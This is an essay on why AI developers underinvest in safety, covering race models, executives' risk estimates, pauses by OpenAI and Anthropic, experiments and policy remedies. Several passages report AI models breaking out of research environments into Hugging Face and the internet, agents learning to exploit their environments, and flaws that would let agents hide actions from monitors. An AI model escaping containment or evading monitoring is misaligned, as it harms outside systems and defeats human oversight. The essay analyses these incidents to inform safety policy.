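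Suppose that launching an AI system would be a mistake, and that each developer able to launch it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. With one developer, the chance of a launch is 10%. With ten developers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches it is 65%. If all ten relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 10%. Real developers read much of the same research but test their own models privately, so the true figure would probably lie between the two.

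This is the best support for Barnett's diagnosis. These developers count all the harm to others and don't want to beat one another, yet they are likely to launch a system they would all reject if they knew the facts. Making them pay for harm to others would change nothing, because they already count it. They need to share their evidence, or to agree on how many of them must be convinced before anyone launches.

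A careful developer could also correct for the problem by itself. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. A developer that finds itself alone in wanting to launch should likewise wonder what the others know. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's tests are right 90% of the time. A developer whose own tests indicate safety should put the chance of danger at 10%. If one other developer's independent tests indicate danger, that chance rises to 50%, and if two do, to 90%.

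Competition makes this correction harder. A rival that urges caution may have worrying test results, or it may be behind and want time to catch up. If developers can't tell which, they have less reason to revise their own estimates. A developer that stands to gain a lot from launching also has a motive to believe that the rival only wants time to catch up.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an opposing essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support the principle. That is a good reason not to apply it to every new idea, but a weaker reason to let one developer risk extinction, because no surviving society can have a record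 of risks that ended in its extinction.

Disagreement about the risk also makes it harder for developers to trust each other. Suppose the true hazard is 10% a month but one developer believes it is 1%. If that developer would gain 5% a month by continuing, it will continue even when its rival stops. It is rational given what it believes, but its rival has as much reason to fear it as if it were irrational. For two developers to trust each other, each must know the risk and also know that the other knows it.

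The harm done by disagreement also depends on developers' incentives. Suppose the true risk of a launch is 10%, and ten developers estimate it at 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 17%, which average to 10%. If each accepts risks of up to 4%, as the developer who cared about nine ordinary people did, only the most optimistic one would launch, and it would not if it knew the true risk. If each accepts risks of up to 20%, as the selfish developer did, all ten would launch even if they knew the true risk.

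## What AI developers have said and done

The three diagnoses imply different behaviour. If developers neglect safety because others bear the harm, they should become more careful once accidents start to cost them money or attract regulators' attention. If the problem is ignorance, they should change course when they learn their systems are more dangerous than they thought. If the problem is competition, they should offer to slow down together but do little alone. In 2026 developers behaved in all three ways, and much of what they did fits more than one diagnosis.

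### Executives' estimates of the danger

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that the danger is large. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion essay to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked how likely human extinction was within a year of roughly human-level AI. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

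These are guesses about different outcomes, and Amodei's seems to include disasters that most people would survive. The guesses show that the executives knew about the danger, though Legg's wide range also shows how little anyone knew about its size.

A selfish person could accept such odds. By the earlier formula, someone who accepts a 10% risk of death must value success at least one ninth as much as their life. At a 25% risk, the minimum is one third. The head of an AI company might well value success that highly.

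Elon Musk gave a different reason in June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI, then realised it was happening with or without him, and would rather be "a participant" than "a spectator". Developers in Tan's model reason the same way when they expect a rival to launch anyway. Musk added that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats this reasoning as only a small part of the explanation. It argues that people in the field have become used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and the lower of Amodei's figures is 10,000 times that. Founders also tend to be optimistic about their own plans, and the people who were most worried in 2015 didn't found OpenAI. Some executives may also repeat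 the warnings without really believing them, much as people can calmly discuss human extinction but would be horrified to learn that their own child had cancer.

If this is right, better information might not change much, because the executives have already heard the arguments. This account would also help explain why the bank executives of 2006 took disastrous risks with their own fortunes. But the evidence is weak. The essay describes inventors whose own work hurt them, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. These examples don't show how common such people are, and the essay presents its claims about what executives privately feel as a guess. A better test is whether executives make real sacrifices when the danger grows.

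### Offers to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

These answers suggest that developers are in a contest, but they don't show whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A developer that planned to break a joint pause would also have good reason to give the same answer as Hassabis. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he at least feared others would cheat.

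Anthropic's first pledge to slow down also applied only if every rival slowed down, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal newsletter. The newsletter argued in June that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In July an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the problem of trust. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

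On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. One would expect this in a stag hunt once somebody offers to cooperate.

Endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice, however, and the endorsements may also have served the companies' interests. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown would help developers financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would like to see a path to profit. Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of a slowdown, also had a financial interest in his position, because he heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry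 slowed down.

Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, because a court could treat a private agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Even developers that trusted one another might hesitate for this reason, so the lack of a formal agreement is weak evidence of distrust.

### OpenAI's pauses

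OpenAI slowed its own development before Amodei's essay appeared, without waiting for its rivals. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

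OpenAI's explanation supports the ignorance diagnosis. Before the breach, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Axios also reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the breach. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. If OpenAI had understood this earlier, it might have prevented the breach even with the same incentives.

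But monitoring is expensive, and developers decide how much to do. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. OpenAI had saved that money on every run it left unmonitored, while outsiders such as Hugging Face bore part of the risk. The externality may therefore partly explain OpenAI's ignorance.

The pause is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the contest, in which no company slows down alone. It fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which a leading company slows down by itself if the danger to its own profits is high enough. OpenAI also had its own systems to protect, and a two-week pause gives up only about 15% of a three-month lead.

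Danger was the most likely reason for the restrictions, since the first ones came immediately after the breach and months before California sued. Reputation and law may have mattered too. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down, but that the White House planned to vet the most capable models before their wide release. A developer expecting such rules might want to show that it could restrain itself. Customers probably had little influence on the decision, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for them continued throughout.

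The new safeguards failed within about a month. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

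The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

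OpenAI evidently didn't know how weak its defences were, even after the August overhaul. But once it stopped training so that it could look for flaws, it found many of them within 11 days. It could perhaps have run a similar search before July, although earlier models may not have been good enough at hacking to find the same flaws.

The search also benefited other people. It uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, and Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI uses open-source software itself, so it had its own reasons to look, but everyone who installs the update gains without paying for the search.

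OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and that it acted on this commitment in the summer pause. The pauses make the promise more credible. But OpenAI still decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, and it has not shown that it would accept a delay long enough to make it fall behind its competitors.

### Anthropic's delay

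Anthropic slowed down without an accident forcing it to. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, from November to at least January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January.

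*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial." He wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. In practice, Anthropic would lose less than six weeks, because its smaller projects can make up some of the lost time.

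Tech Trenches reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, that delay was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay that made the news.

Tech Trenches nevertheless doubts that the new delay shows much restraint. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the security work is finished. The company had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after trading began. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models in November.

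The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date. In the same document, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic could release finished models and still delay the next one, but those releases mean the delay cost it little in sales that autumn.

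Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, according to Tech Trenches, and 16% over the day, according to UA.News. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise doesn't show how much investors liked the delay.

The most revealing evidence for the contest is the difference between what Anthropic will do alone and what it wants everyone to do. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic apparently thinks a wait four to six times as long is worthwhile if its rivals have to wait too. It describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, so it might lengthen it later, but a developer with no competitors would have less reason to start with such a short wait.

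Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar argument in an essay a few hours later. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety methods improved. They wrote that without shared rules, careful companies would lose to less careful ones. UA.News reports that they suggested tracking progress by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This is a serious weakness, because rivals can't keep to a common limit if they can't tell who has passed it.

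Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Critics suspect that they want regulation mainly to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Amodei's latest proposals only partly fit the accusation. They would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. They would also let states pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules, which a company that wanted only protection would have little reason to ask for.

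Others think Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely, but he believes the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

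Barnett's diagnosis fits this disagreement. Amodei and Lifland both want to avoid a catastrophe but differ mainly about how hard that is. If Lifland is right, Anthropic could bear all the harm from its decisions and still stop too late, because it would have misjudged the difficulty. But Amodei also argues against pausing because authoritarian states might build AI first, so competition with them would still affect his decision even if he accepted Lifland's view of the risk.

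### What developers spend on safety

A developer's own budget would be better evidence than its essays, but the available figures are too incomplete to show whether it spends enough.

OpenAI's 20% is the most precise of these figures. It is the extra computing power needed to monitor certain runs, as a percentage of what those runs use, and not the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety. If the monitored runs used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would add about 2% to the total. OpenAI also says that the amount varies a lot by type of work. The figure excludes alignment research and the work of the engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's systems.

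OpenAI said the work after the breach caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but didn't give an amount. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The research delays may have cost far more, but nobody has published an estimate.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others are moving. The size of this change depends on the size of the technical staff, since 150 people would be 15% of a staff of 1,000 but only 3% of a staff of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't show how many people worked on safety before. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities as well.

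Even with complete budgets, it would be unclear what to count as safety spending. Protecting model weights makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous system, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property. A developer that bore none of the harm to others would still pay for much of this security. Spending on precautions that protect outsiders and do little for the developer would best distinguish the diagnoses, but neither company reports it separately.

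### An experiment on racing

Real developers face danger, publicity, regulation and competition at once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a much simpler race, in which the participants knew the exact risks.

Researchers recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If only one player chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. If both chose unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose safe, each earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and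 tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules make small lapses very attractive. The table shows a player's average points in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

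| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player can win the prize with one unsafe round, which carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Developers in Polborn's model face the same temptation to be slightly less careful than a rival. But if both players in the game respond to each other by choosing unsafe in every round, each averages about 7 points, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

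Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who disliked risk in a separate test to make fewer unsafe choices, but the results did not support this. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the group with the highest risk.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had both chosen independently between safe and unsafe in the previous round, the comparison is clearest for those who had played safe. Their odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This fits the contest diagnosis, since one player's recklessness seems to have encouraged the other's. It also resembles the developers' offers to slow down if everyone else does.

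The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe next by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for players' first choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe and their rival had chosen safe, the same estimates imply that being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

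Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much came from the extra points.

The results still count against the idea that people race only because they don't know the danger, since participants were told exactly how their choices affected their risk. They also show that people can make unsafe choices without the externality of accidents that hurt others, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether rivals are careful when a catastrophe would hurt them both. That would require a version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' points.

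## What taxes, liability, common limits and research would each fix

The three explanations for underinvestment in safety call for different remedies. Charging developers for the harm they cause others would address the externality, a common limit on speed would address the race between developers, and testing and research would address ignorance about the risks. In practice these remedies depend on one another. For example, a charge for expected harm requires an estimate of that harm, which testing and research would help provide.

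### Taxes when developers are optimistic

A government could charge Pigou's tax after the harm happens, which amounts to full liability, or in advance, based on the harm it expects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares the two in a model where the developer may be more optimistic than the regulator.

The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. In the second, it decides whether to release or withdraw the system, based on what it has learned. The system's wider effects harm the developer only as much as they harm one household, so in a country of a million households the developer takes into account about a millionth of the harm.

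Charging for actual harm works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but it can fail if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a system would earn $2 billion, and the regulator expects it to do $5 billion of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $1 billion. Even knowing it must pay for all the harm, the developer expects a profit of $1 billion, so it releases the system. A developer that was certain its system was harmless would ignore the liability.

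Charging $5 billion in advance would prevent this release whatever the developer believed. But advance charges don't lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects good test results and a profitable release afterwards, so it wants to test on more people than the regulator would. In the model, a test on µ people reveals useful information with probability

(µ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people needed to be sure of learning something. Suppose κ is 1 million and α is 0.5. A test on 40,000 people then has a 20% chance of being informative. If the regulator thinks this is the best size, a developer that expects to gain twice as much from the information would test on 160,000 people. That doubles the chance of learning something but exposes four times as many people to a possibly harmful system.

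The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew how optimistic each developer was. But the right tax is lower for a pessimistic developer, so every developer has a reason to exaggerate its fears. If the regulator has to set one rate for all developers, it can get the amount of testing right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control. The regulator limits the size of the test, looks at the results, and then approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Direct control also works when the developer couldn't pay for the harm, because it doesn't depend on collecting money. In the model, it achieves the best possible outcome for society, a conclusion they kept in the May 2026 version of the paper.

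Earlier versions of the paper were less favourable to this policy. The first version, from 2023, found that requiring approval or tests was not enough. Combining mandatory tests with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers could pay only limited damages. The September 2024 revision adds that testing and approval have a weakness because the developer also chooses how ambitious its system will be. A regulator can reject a dangerous system, but that doesn't ensure that the developer designs the one that would be best for society. Liability can affect the design, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it from the start.

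The 2025 version assumes that the developer has already designed the system, so the problem doesn't arise. Its result therefore supports approval without liability less strongly than it first appears to. This version also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, which wouldn't be true if criminals had already copied the system's weights. Limiting the number of test users would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test that had no public users.

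### Punitive damages for near misses

Even a developer with accurate beliefs will give too little weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If an AI system caused minor harm in a way that showed its developer had risked far worse harm, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or stop the courts from functioning.

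Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident of the same kind that leads to a lawsuit. If the court would award $1 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer expects to pay $100 million, so it takes the full risk into account.

American courts might not allow a $1 billion punitive award. If the accident itself did $5 million of damage, the award would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. If the true chance was one in ten million, the right award would be $100 million rather than $1 billion.

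Liability also works only if somebody sues. Weil's proposal might cover accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face decided not to go to court. Large punitive damages would give developers another reason to hide small accidents, or to avoid finding out what caused them, much as DuPont's executives put off a study of C8 until somebody sued. The worst disaster might also come without a smaller one first.

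Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. This could help if developers are too optimistic, because an insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and charges for it in advance. However, no insurer could pay for a $100 trillion disaster either, so insurers would have no financial reason to include the full loss in their premiums.

Current law is much more modest. The lawsuits that California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought against OpenAI will test how far existing American law covers damage by AI agents. The Trump administration has been wary of expanding liability. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, including AI,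 in products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people injured by a defective system claim compensation without proving that its producer was careless. Some insurers may be narrowing their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI to take effect in January 2026. A business whose policy includes them must bear those losses itself or find separate cover.

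### How much a common limit would achieve

Charging developers for the harm they cause others doesn't remove their desire to win. Gan tried to estimate how much of a race comes from that desire and how much comes from developers ignoring the danger they create for one another.

In his main example, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

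Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the hazard, but a month's delay costs a developer 2.75% of what it expects to gain. Of this, 0.25% is the cost of getting the money later, and 2.5% comes from a lower chance of winning. A developer that counted all the danger from its own research would accept the delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points. But it counts only its own third of the loss, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 8.25 points. (Total hazard is slightly different from probability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the chance of disaster is about 11%.)

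The general formula for the required reduction is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the externality or both. The 37 months come from applying his formula for arrival dates.

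| | Required reduction in hazard | Computing power for capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 points | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| No externality between developers | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first accounts for 91% of the reduction in risk that the common rule achieves. If Gan instead removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

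The order in which Gan removes the two forces matters because they multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times as much reason to slow down, which triples the effect of the contest. Gan credits this extra effect to whichever force he removes first. There is no single correct way to divide it, just as there is no correct way to divide a rectangle's area between its length and width.

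The result also depends on the size of the risk. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. Charging for harm, so that developers count the danger to one another, would then reduce the risk to about 8%. That is slightly more effective than removing the contest, which would reduce it to about 10%.

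These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how decisive the contest must be to explain this, so the contest's importance is partly built into the model. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to explain such a fast race without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though he expects it to be higher in a race at full speed.

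Gan's externality includes only the harm that developers do to each other. Each of his three developers bears a third of the losses he counts, whereas in an actual catastrophe most of the losses would fall on the public. His results therefore provide little evidence about Barnes's claim that developers underinvest because society bears the losses. The common rule sets the pace that is best for developers. The public might prefer a slower pace because of its own losses, or a faster one because customers gain from better AI.

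A rule this strict would be hard to adopt, because limiting capability research to 0.06% of computing power would nearly stop it. If the rule could delay the final system by at most a year, the lowest-risk outcome that suited the developers would still carry a 47% risk. If one developer alone cut its share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to just 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%.

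Antitrust law could discourage developers from agreeing on a limit, so *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends legislation or official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are lawful. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

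### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint commitment so far doesn't limit speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results.

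In one commitment that relates directly to the breach of Hugging Face, the companies agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor. The accord also contains no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, although its text suggests that turning the commitments into law might make sense later.

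Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. But it could make development safer. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in his model would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but developers would respond to the lower danger by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4%.

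Better safety research has a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their original pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But they would speed up, which would offset about a quarter of the improvement, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

This is a good argument against relying on audits alone, but it doesn't show that audits are useless. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work, such as how often an auditor would find a weakness like those that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. The model also gives developers no revenue from serving customers during the race. In reality, a developer that moved computing power into research would lose sales, so the model may overstate how willing developers are to do it.

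### Publishing every discovery

Gan found that developers would reach the same pace as under the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None of them could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each developer would share the benefits and the danger in the same proportion and have no private reason to go faster than the group wanted.

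The theory requires complete and immediate publication. A developer that waited three months to publish would have a three-month lead, and one that kept its best research secret would have a lasting advantage. Gan leaves out that published discoveries would also help foreign rivals. He also leaves out criminals who might use the discoveries, because he considers only the danger that AI will escape human control. Publishing a better way to train hacking agents might reduce a developer's lead but make attacks on hospitals easier.

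Publishing safety research is less risky, but it doesn't have the same effect on competition between developers. A developer could share every method it has for detecting deception and still race to build a more capable model. It could also let rivals see how much computing power it uses for safety, without publishing its discoveries. That wouldn't remove its lead either, but it could help rivals check that it is keeping an agreement.

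### What testing can reveal and who would pay

Testers can look for many of the dangers that Barnett thinks developers fail to foresee. Experts can try to make a model help with a cyberattack, or put it in a simulated company and see whether it exceeds its instructions. A trial with ordinary users can reveal mistakes and uses that the experts didn't think of. Regulators already supervise similar trials in other industries. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a scheme that lets companies try new financial products on a limited number of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Regulators have also allowed trials of self-driving cars in restricted areas.

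Short tests are much worse at revealing slow effects than immediate ones. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for a month. The trial could show that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, but not whether ten years of relying on it would make people worse at judging advice for themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues' model lets effects during a test differ from long-run effects, so some uncertainty remains even after an informative test. This remaining uncertainty is close to Barnett's knowledge problem.

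Altman has said that the only way to deal with AI's long-term risks is to "ship product and learn". A regulator could let developers do this in stages, allowing 10,000 users, then a million, and stopping the rollout if the evidence became worrying, though this would offer little protection against a sudden catastrophe.

Testing is expensive, and Guerreiro and colleagues think that regulating AI this way around the world would require large public investment in computing power and expertise. Who should pay depends partly on who can use the results. A test of one developer's model mainly informs the decision to release that model, so the developer can reasonably pay for it as a cost of selling the product. But a developer that chooses its own tester may prefer one that finds few problems. The developer could instead pay a fee to a regulator, which would choose the tester.

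General research, such as work on a better test for deception, is a public good, so taxes or a fee on all developers should fund it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has a small voluntary fund for independent safety research. Felstead also suggests that developers could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers that can't afford extensive tests.

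### Remedies for more than one cause

Governments don't have to settle the dispute between Barnes and Barnett before acting, because some policies would help whichever of them is right. A law requiring every developer to pass the same tests before releasing a powerful model would reduce ignorance. The regulator could consider harm to the public when deciding whether to approve a model, and a careful developer would be less afraid of losing customers to a rival that skipped the tests. But the approval would have to cover internal use too, or developers could keep racing inside their own research clusters, where the breach of Hugging Face began.

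If a developer reported how its agents had escaped, its rivals could fix the same weakness before their own agents found it. Public accident reports would also help victims sue and customers avoid careless developers. Because fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, the law could require it and penalize hiding an accident more than having one.

Felstead lists another option, an agreement that developers will pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. A pause would give them time to investigate, and none would lose its position if the others paused too. The agreement would protect the public less if developers chose the threshold themselves, because they could set it at a level of risk that suited them.

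In the hypothetical $100 billion disaster, three developers each spent only $161 million on safety, for different reasons. A law requiring each of them to spend $461 million would correct the underspending even if nobody knew the reasons for it.

However, the regulator would have to know how much safety spending to require. If it put the initial risk at 2% instead of the true 10%, it would require about $300 million, and the mistake would cost society about $240 million on average. If it put the risk at 50%, it would require about $621 million, and the mistake would cost about $80 million. In this example, underestimating the risk by a factor of five is three times as costly as overestimating it by the same factor, as long as the extra safety work doesn't delay the system's benefits.
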